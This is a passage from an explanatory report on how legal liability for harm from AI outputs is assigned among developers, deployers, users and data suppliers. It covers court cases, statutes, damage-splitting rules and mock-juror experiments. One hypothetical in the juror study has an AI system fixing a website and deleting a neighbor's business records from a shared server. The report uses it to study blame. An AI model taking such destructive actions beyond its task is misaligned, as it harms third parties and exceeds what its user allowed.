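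The deployer is easier to treat as the employer than the developer is. Hilbert thinks agency law fits deployers well but finds it unclear how it would reach the company that trained the system. The answer might depend on where the model runs. A developer that runs the model on its own computers for every request is a little like a staffing firm that can recall the workers it sends out. If the deployer has downloaded the model, the developer is more like a school, which isn't liable for its graduates' mistakes.

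In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider who is acting when an AI agent does something, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The AI company Perplexity offers a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the appeals court lifted the order.

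The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The judges thus knew that both the user and Perplexity directed the assistant, but they held that the user, and not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person," according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals.

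The judges had struggled with the comparison at the hearing in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then went into Amazon's computers itself. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Stockopedia reported both remarks.

The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court also did not rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining access. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman predicts that courts will now examine what each provider does to help its users, and will treat a provider that does too much as the legally relevant actor. He also points out that Perplexity's users may still be exposed, since the court noted that Amazon can enforce its terms of service against them.

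Calling the assistant a tool makes sense under a hacking law, because the user decided to visit Amazon. It makes less sense when someone is injured. If the assistant bought the wrong medicine, Perplexity's servers would have determined the click that caused the harm, and the user might never have seen it. The crane case suggests that Perplexity should be liable for that click, even though the user chose the task.

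### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." They can therefore no longer avoid liability, as Matthias feared they would, by arguing that a machine acted on its own and nobody controlled it.

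The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the defense it bars, that the AI itself was to blame. AI companies had instead relied on arguments such as free speech and Section 230. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI. That fear seems exaggerated, because under the final text, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that other people, such as users, were at fault.

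In the analysis's example, a company sells navigation software for self-driving cars without testing it on road closures. A car reaches an unmarked closure, speeds up and hits a pedestrian. The company is liable because it skipped the tests, whatever the software "decided." If it had tested thoroughly, AB 316 would not make it liable. The statute stops a company from blaming the AI as an independent wrongdoer, but it does not attribute the AI's conduct to the company, as vicarious liability would.

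Defendants may also try to rephrase the argument. AB 316 forbids them from arguing that "the AI did it on its own" but not that "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it," which is close in meaning. Judges could distinguish the two arguments by requiring evidence for the second, such as tests that looked for this kind of failure and found none.

### What the victim has to prove

The routes differ most in what they require a victim to prove about the wrong itself.

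| | Negligence | Product liability | Vicarious liability, judging the system as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong | Someone at the company failed to take reasonable care | The design or the warnings were defective | A person who gave this answer in that job would have been careless |
| Link to the company | It owed the victim a duty of care | It made or sold the product | The system was doing its work |
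| Main evidence | Company records and industry practice | Comparison with a safer design | The conversation, and what a careful person would have answered |
| Losing money without an injury | Sometimes covered | Rarely covered | Covered if the company would answer for a person's mistake |

Under the third route, the man with bromide poisoning would need a record of the conversation and a pharmacist's testimony about what a careful adviser would have told him. He would not need OpenAI's test results or an expert on model training. He would still have to prove that the answer led him to eat the bromide, and his missing chat log would weaken his case under all three routes.

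The third route would also have the widest effect on deployers, because they would pay for mistakes they could neither foresee nor fix. NEDA would have been liable for any harm from Tessa's diet advice even if nobody had told it about the new generator. A court would add the system's share of the blame to the deployer's own, much as it does with an employee's. This is harsh on a small charity or a dentist who rents a booking chatbot, but they already bear the same risk when they hire a receptionist, and they can buy insurance. They can also try to negotiate reimbursement from the developer, although a dentist has little bargaining power with a company the size of OpenAI.

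## Dividing the damages among several responsible parties

A court that finds several parties liable for one harm has to decide how much each of them pays, and who covers the share of any party that cannot pay.

Suppose a company offers a housecleaning chatbot built on another firm's model. A user asks how to get mold off a bathroom wall, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off toxic gas. The fumes spread through a shared vent and injure the woman next door. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $60,000, and the jury values her pain at $40,000, so her damages total $100,000.

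The deployer's system prompt told the model to leave out safety warnings. The developer never tested whether its model recommended dangerous mixtures. The user ignored the label on the bleach bottle. A data supplier had sold the developer cleaning recipes that it described as tested, several of which contained this mixture. The jury puts 40% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the developer, 10% on the supplier and 20% on the user, who has no money or insurance.

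### When one party can't pay

Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. The neighbor collects $40,000 from the deployer, $30,000 from the developer and $10,000 from the supplier. She gets $80,000 and bears the user's $20,000 share herself, although she did nothing wrong.

Under *joint and several liability*, the plaintiff may collect the whole $100,000 from any one of the responsible parties. If she collects it from the developer, the developer can then bring claims for *contribution* against the others. It recovers $40,000 from the deployer and $10,000 from the supplier, but nothing from the user, who cannot pay, so it bears $50,000 merely because she chose it. A court can avoid this by dividing the user's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. The deployer then bears $50,000, the developer $37,500 and the supplier $12,500.

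States mix these rules in different ways. In California, where families have brought many of the suits against OpenAI, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills but only severally liable for pain and other noneconomic losses. The neighbor would collect $92,000, made up of all $60,000 of her bills and wages but only 80% of the $40,000 for her pain. In a suit over a teenager's death, the largest loss is often the parents' loss of their child's company, which is noneconomic, so the division of fault can greatly affect how much they collect. California courts have made an exception for companies that made and sold the same defective product, so a product liability claim might still make the developer and the deployer each liable for everything.

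| Rule | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Supplier pays | Neighbor bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several, collected from the developer, user's share not divided | $40,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, user's share divided | $50,000 | $37,500 | $12,500 | $0 |
| California's mixture, user's share of economic losses divided | $46,000 | $34,500 | $11,500 | $8,000 |

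The usual objection to joint liability is that it can make a party pay far more than it deserves. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt on a driving ride when her fiancé's car hit hers. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and Disney had to pay 86% of her damages. Florida's legislature has since ended joint liability in most cases. Under joint liability, a small data supplier has reason to fear the same result as Disney if the larger companies in the chain go bankrupt.

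The argument for joint liability is that each defendant's carelessness was necessary for the injury, so even a defendant that pays for all of it pays only for harm it helped cause. Someone has to bear the missing share, and it seems fairer to put it on a company that was partly at fault than on a blameless victim. Dividing the missing share among the solvent parties answers much of the objection, since the supplier in the example pays an extra $2,500 rather than an extra $90,000. This helps the supplier much less if the deployer and the developer are both bankrupt.

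Several liability would hurt victims of AI outputs especially often, because the user is frequently the party most at fault and the least able to pay. If a jury put 90% of the fault for a shooting on a gunman who could not pay and 10% on the chatbot company, the families would collect only a tenth of their losses. Florida's rule has an exception that may prevent this. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the state's Supreme Court held that a store accused of careless security could not reduce its share by assigning fault to the man who shot a customer in its parking lot. The legislature changed this for property owners in 2023, but the families suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting can argue that the exception still applies to other defendants.

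*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nationwide exception that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. The exception is meant to protect victims from jurors who want to blame the AI and, when they learn that they can't, shift some of that blame to the victim. Another argument for the exception is that AI outputs usually have several contributors, at least one of whom is often unreachable.

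Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame people who aren't in court. In states where a jury can assign fault to absent parties, a developer might argue that anonymous web authors deserve 15% of the fault. In the courtroom, only the victim has a reason to defend those authors, because the victim would lose $15,000 if the jury agreed.

A settlement can also leave the victim with less than her full award. Suppose the neighbor settles with the deployer for $25,000 before trial. Some states subtract that sum from her award, so she can still collect $75,000 from the others. Other states subtract the deployer's 40% share, so she can collect at most $60,000 from the others, for a total of $85,000. In those states, she has to guess the jury's percentages before she settles.

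### The victim's own fault, and sudden jumps

Now suppose the neighbor smelled the fumes but stayed in her bedroom for an hour with the window shut, and the jury assigns her 20% of the fault. The others share the remaining 80% in the same proportions as before, so the deployer has 32%, the developer 24%, the user 16% and the supplier 8%. Under comparative fault, she can recover at most $80,000. If liability is several and the user can't pay, she gets $64,000.

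A few states still follow *contributory negligence*, under which a victim with any fault at all gets nothing. Most others deny recovery only when the victim's share of the fault reaches a threshold, which is 50% in some states and anything above 50% in others. If the neighbor were exactly 50% at fault, she would get nothing in the first group and up to $50,000 in the second. The threshold is meant to stop someone mostly responsible for her own injury from making others pay for it. But a jury can't measure fault to the nearest percentage point, so a large sum may depend on a difference that nobody can justify.

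Some states apply a similar threshold to joint liability, so only a defendant with more than half of the fault can owe the whole award. Nobody in the example has that much, so the neighbor gets $80,000 if she is faultless. If the jury had put 51% on the deployer and 19% on the developer, she could have collected all $100,000 from the deployer.

A defendant can also pass such a threshold because of someone else's fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a driver who had allegedly been drinking hit a pedestrian with his wife's company car. The jury put 45% of the fault on the wife's employer and 19% on the wife. In Pennsylvania a defendant generally must have at least 60% of the fault to be jointly liable, so the trial judge limited the employer's liability to its 45%, according to Midpage. In March 2021 an appeals court disagreed. The wife had the car as part of her job, so her share also counted as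 her employer's, which brought the employer's total to 64%, as the law firm Marshall Dennehey (2021) explained. The employer therefore owed the whole judgment of about $13 million instead of a little under $6 million.

The result would be the same if the deployer were a cleaning company and the user were its employee, asking the chatbot about a customer's bathroom. The employee's 20% would bring the company's share to exactly 60%, and in Pennsylvania the neighbor could collect all the damages from the company.

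The judges in *Spencer* also suggested that the 60% threshold applies only if the victim's own fault is at issue. According to The Legal Intelligencer (2021), they held that the older rule of joint and several liability governs when the victim is faultless. On that reading, the neighbor in the original example could, in Pennsylvania, collect her full loss from any of the companies, whatever its share of the fault. *The Pennsylvania Superior Court Suggests a New Limitation* (Koch, Beitz and Becker, 2021) classifies this part of the opinion as dicta, meaning remarks the court didn't need for its decision, so other judges are free to disagree. Business groups urged the court to rehear the case, but it declined in May 2021 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2021).

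### Setting the percentages by intent

Every figure so far depends on the percentages the jury assigns. The *Restatement (Third)* lists two factors for jurors to weigh: each party's conduct, including what it knew and intended, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. It gives no method for converting these factors into percentages.

Hilbert proposes organizing the judgment for AI systems into five layers of human decisions. Someone chooses the objective that training will optimize. The developer selects the data and tunes the model. The deployer decides who will use it, with what instructions and safeguards. The user writes the prompt. After release, the people operating or relying on the system have a continuing duty to notice harm and correct it.

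At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the decision was the party's own deliberate act, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility follows. A party's share grows with how specifically it intended the output and with what it knew or should have known. The second factor will usually matter more, since nobody intends most harmful answers.

In the example, this would probably raise the deployer's share above 40%, because the deployer asked for answers without safety warnings and the model gave one. The developer chose only how likely such an answer was, although it could foresee that a model with many users would sometimes recommend a dangerous mixture. The user wanted to get rid of mold. The supplier is hard to place in Hilbert's table. Its recipe named the exact mixture, but the table treats the choice of data as the developer's decision and has no row for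 companies that sell data.

The fifth layer is a useful addition. If the deployer had done nothing after three customers complained about fumes in the weeks before the accident, most people would blame it more, even though the script, the model and the prompt were the same. Jurors who looked only at how the companies built the chatbot would miss this.

Hilbert also thinks clear warnings can move responsibility down the chain, for example from a developer that publishes its model to the companies that build on it. That seems fair if the developer told deployers to test for dangerous mixtures and gave them a way to do it. It is less fair to a household user, who may see a general warning about mistakes every day but can't tell which answers it applies to.

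Companies could exploit a standard based on specific intent. A general instruction such as "keep answers under thirty words" might remove the same warning as the specific instruction "leave out safety warnings." If a vaguer script meant a smaller share of the damages, deployers' lawyers would tell them to write vaguely. Jurors can avoid this by looking at what the deployer knew about the effects of its script, which testing would have shown.

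Hilbert would fall back on joint and several liability when several parties' choices produced a harm that can't be divided among them. Most harmful AI outputs, including the bleach recipe, fit that description. In practice, then, the victim could often collect the full damages from any one company, and Hilbert's approach would mostly decide how the companies later divide that amount among themselves.

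### Setting the percentages by causal contribution

Jurors could instead rely on experiments that rerun the chatbot without the script or with a different model and divide the result with a method such as the Shapley value. The advantage is that all sides can check the evidence. In the example, the experiments might show that the warning reappears in nearly every answer once the deployer's instruction is removed, which would justify a large share for the deployer.

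Measuring causal shares by rerunning the chatbot gives odd results for the user and the supplier. The user could receive a large share merely for asking how to remove mold, while the method can't measure the user's real fault, which was ignoring the label. The supplier's recipes might get no share if the same mixture appears on thousands of web pages, even though the supplier falsely claimed to have tested them.

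This kind of experiment is better for ruling a party out, for example when the model gives the same answer with and without the deployer's script.

### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Economists usually judge a liability rule by how it will affect people's future behavior. Under Steven Shavell's 1987 theory of accident law, liability belongs with whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this theory to the AI supply chain.

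The deployer in the example could have prevented the injury at no cost by deleting one line. But across all the chatbots built on the same model, the developer may be able to prevent this kind of accident more cheaply than the deployers can. Suppose 3,000 companies use the model, and each would have to spend $1,000 to check its own chatbot for dangerous mixtures, for a total of $3 million, while the developer could build one filter for all of them for $500,000.

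Making the developer pay the entire $100,000 would give it a strong reason to build the filter, but would do little to deter deployers from telling their chatbots to skip warnings. Darapaneni and colleagues argue more generally that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party with nothing at stake may do too little. They complain that a person who approves an AI system's last step is often exposed to liability while whoever designed the faulty part is not.

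Dividing the damages can also weaken a party's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose an accident is certain to cause a $100,000 loss unless the developer runs a test that costs $35,000. The test is worth running, but if the developer expects to pay only 30% of the loss, the test saves it $30,000, and it has a financial reason to skip the test. Jurors can correct this by treating the skipped test as serious fault and raising the developer's share, but only if they learn what the test would have cost and what it would have prevented.

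De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study the split of damages between the developer and the person who acts on an answer. In their model, a professional such as a doctor or an architect decides whether to do something that may injure others. The AI system is reliable with probability *p*, and an unreliable answer is right half the time by luck, so an answer is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2. The professional can pay to check the answer, which exposes some unreliable answers. The developer can pay to raise *p*, but its customers can't see how much it has spent.

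If the professional is liable, they check when checking is worthwhile and act sensibly on the result, but the developer has no reason to spend money on accuracy. If the developer is liable, it improves the system, but the professional has less reason to check and may use the system partly so they can blame someone else. De Chiara and colleagues find that the professional should be liable only if liability makes them check and the checking is critical.

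The value of checking falls as systems improve. With *p* at 0.9, about 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and a check that exposes 60% of the unreliable answers would catch 30 of them. With *p* at 0.99, about 5 are wrong and the same check would catch 3, at the same cost. At some point checking isn't worth the money and the developer is the better party to hold liable, so the best rule can change over time. A somewhat better system can also do more harm for a while, because people may stop checking before it is safe to.

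A compromise is to make the developer pay unless the professional failed to check the output. That requires proof of whether the professional checked, which a hospital's records might supply. Nobody could prove that the user in the example didn't read the label. But reading it takes a few seconds, which under the model is a reason to give the user some of the responsibility.

A user who can't pay won't respond much to liability. In a 2005 analysis cited by De Chiara and colleagues, Hay and Spier found that when users injure other people with a product, making the users solely liable works well if they can afford to pay and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. If users can't afford the full damages, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the rest. This supports making the companies cover the $20,000 the user can't pay, which also helps the neighbor.

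The principles conflict most over the developer's share. Of the three companies that worked on the chatbot's training and instructions, the developer had the least specific intention, yet it may be able to prevent the most harm per dollar. A reasonable way to combine the principles is to set the percentages by fault and proven causation, as juries already try to do, and use the economic argument to decide who covers any share that can't be collected.

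### Colorado's division between developers and deployers

Darapaneni and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated this liability. Colorado has come close in one area. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law creates no new right to sue but establishes how fault is divided between developers and deployers when someone sues for discrimination under existing law.

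The law therefore doesn't cover the housecleaning chatbot. Suppose instead that a landlord's screening software unlawfully rejects an applicant because of her race, costing her $100,000, and that the landlord is 40% at fault and the developer 30%. The text that the Colorado General Assembly passed divides fault only "among deployers and developers," in proportion to their relative fault. If nobody else's fault counted, the landlord would owe about $57,000 and the developer about $43,000. The law doesn't expand joint and several liability, and Colorado's ordinary rule for injuries is several liability, under which each party owes only its own share. If the landlord were bankrupt, the applicant could therefore recover less than half of her loss.

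A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the landlord had bought a program for sorting repair requests and used it to rank applicants, the developer would owe nothing under this rule. This is sensible, but it gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly. The rule limits this by including marketing and advertising, because a developer can't easily sell a tool for screening tenants and disclaim that use in its manual.

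The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general's draft rules from October kept that date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months after the final rules come out. The attorney general has promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

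### The EU's rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the product liability law described earlier, favors the victim much more. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, each can owe all of it. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a liable company owes the victim. The deployer that sold the housecleaning chatbot under its own name and the developer that supplied the model could therefore each owe the neighbor the full $100,000, to the extent that national law compensates her for pain. The user's carelessness and inability to pay would not reduce what either company owes her.

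A company that has paid her can then recover from the other liable parties under national law. The supplier would probably argue that its recipes are information, which the directive doesn't cover. If that argument succeeded and a national court divided the damages in the original 4 to 3 ratio, the deployer would bear about $57,000 and the developer about $43,000.

The directive makes an exception for small software firms. If the developer was a micro or small enterprise when it released the model, a contract in which the deployer waives reimbursement from it is binding. The neighbor can still sue the developer, but if she sues the deployer instead, the deployer may have to absorb the whole loss. This helps start-ups find customers but gives them less reason to be careful.

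Her own fault can still reduce or eliminate her compensation. The directive sets no percentage of fault at which she loses all of it, so national courts decide how much to deduct for the hour she spent in the bedroom.

### Indemnities between companies

Companies often settle these questions among themselves in advance, using agreements such as an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's loss. In 2023, Microsoft said it would protect paying customers whom copyright owners sued over material that its AI software had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise attracts customers and commits Microsoft to invest more in avoiding infringement, since it will pay for mistakes.

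A customer can also promise to reimburse the developer. Suppose the housecleaning company had agreed to cover the developer for any claim arising from its chatbot. After the neighbor collected $100,000 from the developer, the supplier would still pay its $12,500, but the housecleaning company would have to reimburse the developer for the remaining $87,500, instead of the $50,000 it would otherwise bear.

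A deployer's promise to indemnify the developer does not bind the neighbor, who never signed the contract and can still sue the developer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the promise is worthless and the developer bears the loss. An indemnity from the developer can help the neighbor indirectly, because a small deployer backed by a large developer can afford to pay its share.

Nguyen and colleagues left the split between developer and deployer out of their experiment, reasoning that two corporations can negotiate it by contract. That is realistic for Microsoft and OpenAI, but not for a dentist or a small charity.

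In the cases its law covers, Colorado voids any contract clause that makes a deployer cover the developer's own discrimination, or the reverse. Without this ban, a developer with enough bargaining power could sell a discriminatory tool and leave its customers to pay for the consequences. The ban doesn't protect a deployer that used the tool in a way its developer never intended, as long as the developer supplied the documentation the law requires. Both companies can still buy insurance, which also moves the loss to someone else, but an insurer that charges more for a riskier product preserves some of the incentive to prevent harm.

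### Compensation funds and shifted burdens of proof

Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most AI cases but identifies four gaps. Victims struggle to prove each party's contribution when many companies build one system, and to prove fault inside a model that nobody can read. Product liability focuses on the moment of sale, although problems often appear later. Lawsuits take years, while the products change every few months. For the two problems of proof, Hilbert suggests shifting the burden of proof or paying victims from a common fund. No country has yet done either for AI generally. For the slowness of lawsuits, Hilbert suggests a specialized federal agency that could require approval before the riskiest systems are released.

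Under joint and several liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove each company's percentage of fault, because any liable company owes her the full damages. The companies have to argue about the percentages with each other. In places that have several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the division of fault affects how much she can recover from each one.

Hilbert's model for shifting the burden is the US Superfund law on polluted sites, under which a polluter can be liable for the whole cleanup unless it shows a reasonable basis for dividing the cost. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railroads that had leased a chemical company part of its site showed such a basis. The trial judge multiplied their share of the site's area (19%) by the share of its operating years covered by the lease (45%) and by the share of the contamination that involved chemicals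 spilled on their land (two thirds). The result was about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted the 9% share.

The companies behind an AI output can't calculate their shares of the damages from measures as simple as acres and years. The recipe supplier would have to show how much its data influenced one answer, which current methods can't do reliably, and if it failed it could owe $100,000. The developer and deployer control the model and the logs, so they would be better able to prove that their shares were small. A fairer rule would shift the burden of proof only onto parties that hold the evidence.

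A compensation fund would avoid having to decide how much each party owes. The United States taxes each dose of many childhood vaccines and uses the money to compensate people for listed injuries. It presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if the injury appears within a set time. According to Hilbert, about 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators also have to contribute to pooled insurance.

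A fee of a hundredth of a cent per message on ChatGPT's 20 billion weekly messages would raise about $104 million a year, enough to pay $100,000 each to roughly 1,000 people. The neighbor could be paid from this fund without suing anyone, even though the user was broke.

Deciding who qualifies for payment from a fund would be much harder for AI than for vaccines. Doctors can list the reactions a vaccine causes, but AI outputs are involved in poisonings, suicides, lost contracts and ruined reputations, all of which also happen without AI. The fund would either pay for many injuries the outputs didn't cause or need strict criteria that bring back the arguments about causation.

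A flat fee would also charge careful and careless companies the same. Hilbert cites a child safety benchmark on which some systems scored 0% at resisting emotional grooming and manipulation while others scored 90%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. Fees could rise with poor test results or claims against a company, but companies would then have a reason to train for the tests and dispute the claims.

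Hilbert presents such funds as a complement to lawsuits over fault. Keeping those lawsuits is important because they also force companies to produce logs, system prompts and test results. If every victim had to accept a payment from the fund and give up the right to sue, victims would get money sooner but might never learn why the chatbot recommended the mixture.

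## How people and mock jurors divide the blame

In an American trial, a jury would set the percentages in the housecleaning example. Real verdicts can't show how much jurors blame an AI system, because verdict forms have no line for it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recruited 199 US adults online to act as mock jurors in a November 2026 study. They had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

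Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, each of which cost someone $100,000. In the first, a fan cloned a TikTok star's voice, partly with an AI tool, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In the second, a man with a kidney condition fasted on a friend's advice, after ignoring a warning in the diet plan that the friend got from a chatbot. In the third, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot for feedback. The company trained its model on the upload, strangers got the model to reproduce long passages, and the author lost a book deal. In the fourth, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his website, and it deleted a neighbor's business records from their shared server.

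The researchers first taught participants simple tests of carelessness, but-for cause and foreseeability. Participants then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. Next, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault again.

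Of the 190 participants who understood both of their cases well enough, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Participants did so in about 40% of answers about the novel and 37% about the deleted records, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet, where the facts ruled out the AI company as a cause of the harm. Those who thought of everyday AI systems as more humanlike were hardly more likely to blame the AI. One participant gave the AI system 65% of the fault for deleting records without checking, and saw no reason to blame its company separately. Another reasoned that the system could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

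### Where the AI's share goes

Asked about the novel, three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. When they could no longer blame the AI system, they reassigned its 15% in different ways. The table shows their second answers and what the author would collect under two of the rules for dividing damages if the editor had no money.

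| What the participant did | Author | AI company | Editor | Author collects (several) | Author collects (joint and several) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Raised all three shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Moved blame to the author and the editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. For their first measure, they assume that the company should absorb all the blame for its system, as an employer does for an employee. By that measure, nothing leaked in the first participant's answer, 8 points leaked in the second's and 25 in the third's. Their stricter measure counts only the blame that the victim and user receive beyond a proportional increase, which puts leakage at zero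 in the second answer and about 17 points in the third.

By the first measure, blame spread to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). It spread to the user alone in 31 answers, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. By the stricter measure, blame spread in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

The stricter figure is better evidence that people treat victims and users unfairly. American courts that divide a missing party's share usually do so in proportion to the others' fault, so the second participant did nothing unusual. Even the 27% may be too high. In the third participant's answer, the author and the editor together gained 25 points, but removing the AI freed only 15. The other 10 came from the company's share, which removing the AI can't explain, so the participant may have reconsidered the case. The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice with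 the AI still on the list, so it can't separate leakage from people changing their minds.

The setting was also much simpler than a trial. Participants read one paragraph about each accident, with the facts settled, and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses disagree and have to persuade one another. A juror who argued that a company should answer for its own system might stop the leakage, and one who thought the victim foolish might increase it. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike many real jurors. Each case involved only one AI company and no data supplier, so the results don't show how a jury would divide fault among the three companies behind the housecleaning chatbot.

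Participants were much more consistent about who was more at fault than about how much. They were asked whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When their answers counted more heavily against one party, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. When the answers about two parties were identical, the parties' shares of fault were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. Courts divide the money by the exact percentages, which are the least reliable part of a juror's judgment.

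### Do jurors adjust the numbers to avoid a threshold?

Under some of the rules described earlier, a one-point change in fault can decide whether the victim gets anything, or whether one company owes everything. Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors who knew this to move their percentages to the side of the threshold that helped the victim. They told some participants about one of four such rules and the others only about rules without thresholds. They showed everyone what their percentages would mean in dollars.

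Only ten of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had not heard of these rules. Together, the four rules raised the share of answers on the victim's side by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

Participants who moved a share of fault across a threshold rarely mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which saved his claim, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the AI company's fault in the case of the novel from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for all the damages. This participant justified the change by saying the company had assured the editor that the manuscript would be safe, which the case description never suggested. A judge reading such an explanation could not tell that the threshold had affected the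 answer.

The experiment is better at ruling out a large effect overall than under any one rule. For the rule that makes a company with at least 51% of the fault liable for everything, the estimated effect was 6.8 points and could plausibly have been almost 15. Many participants also had no reason to adjust their answers. Only 23% of the relevant answers gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range where a sympathetic juror would be most tempted to reduce it to zero under contributory negligence. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on victims in states where this would bar their claims. However, victims who expect to lose under such a rule may never sue, which weakens that comparison.

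Nguyen and colleagues use these results to support their proposed joint liability exception for generative AI, arguing that jurors are unlikely to invent fault in an innocent company just to get the victim paid. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic spills. But the exception would not help in the 23 cases where the blame moved only to the victim, whose award would still shrink. Telling jurors to count the AI system's conduct as the deployer's might protect those victims too. One participant suggested that rule unprompted, writing that "its creator should bear the burden," but the experiment didn't test such an instruction.

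### The moral crumple zone

Users may attract blame because they are the people closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the nearest human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to absorb the force of a crash. The operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

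One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the operators had misleading information in the control room about the water level, and managers had put off dealing with a clogged pipe for weeks. Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief suspected early on that Uber was not at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off.

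Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technician could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. An innocent chatbot user is much like the technician, since a fluent wrong answer looks the same as a right one. This gives victims another reason to obtain logs and test results early, before a company's account of "misuse" becomes the accepted one. But Elish studied press coverage and official reports, and did not show that juries decide the same way.

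Experiments on shared driving support part of Elish's argument. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about cars that a person and a machine drove together, one as the main driver and the other as the backup. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian, participants blamed the backup, and blamed a machine about as much as a person. When both drivers erred, because the main driver headed toward the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

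People blamed a self-driving car less when a human shared the driving. A fully self-driving car that hit a pedestrian received an average blame rating of 76. The rating fell to 60 when a human backup made the same mistake, and to 49 when a human was the main driver. These ratings combined blame for the car with blame for its manufacturer, so the reduction covered the company too. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might underreact to faults in partly automated cars, and suggested that federal safety rules might have to make up for it.

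The bleach accident resembles the cases in which both drivers erred, because the chatbot gave a dangerous recipe and the user ignored the label. If people judge chatbots as they judge cars, the user's mistake would reduce the companies' shares of the blame too much.

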